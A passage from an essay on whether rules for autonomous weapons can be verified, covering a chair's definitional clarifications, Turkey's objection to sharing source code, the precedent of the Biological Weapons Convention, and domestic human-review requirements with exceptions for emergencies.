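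Another of the chair's clarifications depends on what people had in mind before an attack. A weapon falls outside the definition if it engages a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen, such as a particular formation, but inside it if they choose only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon finds the individual targets itself. Both kinds of attack could leave the same ten burned tanks in a field, so only a record from before the launch could show which kind it was.

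Turkey also stated for the record at that meeting that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Gubrud and Altmann's logs could work without either, but a serious inspection of an agent's software could not. A week later, the chair's summary of the adopted text included no inspections by other states.

### Rules that nobody abroad can check

A rule that rivals can't verify can still change how a government runs its own military. The Pentagon's testers, lawyers and inspectors can see data that rival states can't. If US law required human judgment before each attack, they could examine how long officers spent on each target, and Congress could ask why nobody had watched the video of a target. Engineers would also have to build consoles and logs that made the review possible. Allies could benefit too, because a government can ask to see a partner's records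 before joining an operation.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system, is a mixed precedent. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stockpile. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly built an enormous weapons program, which Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The ban gave officials in law-abiding governments a reason to refuse such work, but it did not stop a government determined to cheat.

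A state can more safely keep a promise that its rivals may break if doing so sacrifices little military advantage. The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, because they had limited military value to a country with nuclear weapons. A lower error rate often helps the force that achieves it, whereas careful human review could give an enemy launcher time to fire. A government that requires such review regardless of what its rivals do therefore needs reasons of its own, such as the belief that the review is required by law or by respect for the dignity of the people under attack.

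A state can reduce the disadvantage of requiring human review by treating emergencies separately. Most strikes on buildings can wait ten minutes, so the state would lose little by reviewing them even if its enemy did not. For incoming missiles, where seconds matter, it could rely on limits set in advance, as navies do with the Phalanx gun. Rivals could not check whether the state had taken the ten minutes for review, but its own investigators could do so from its logs.
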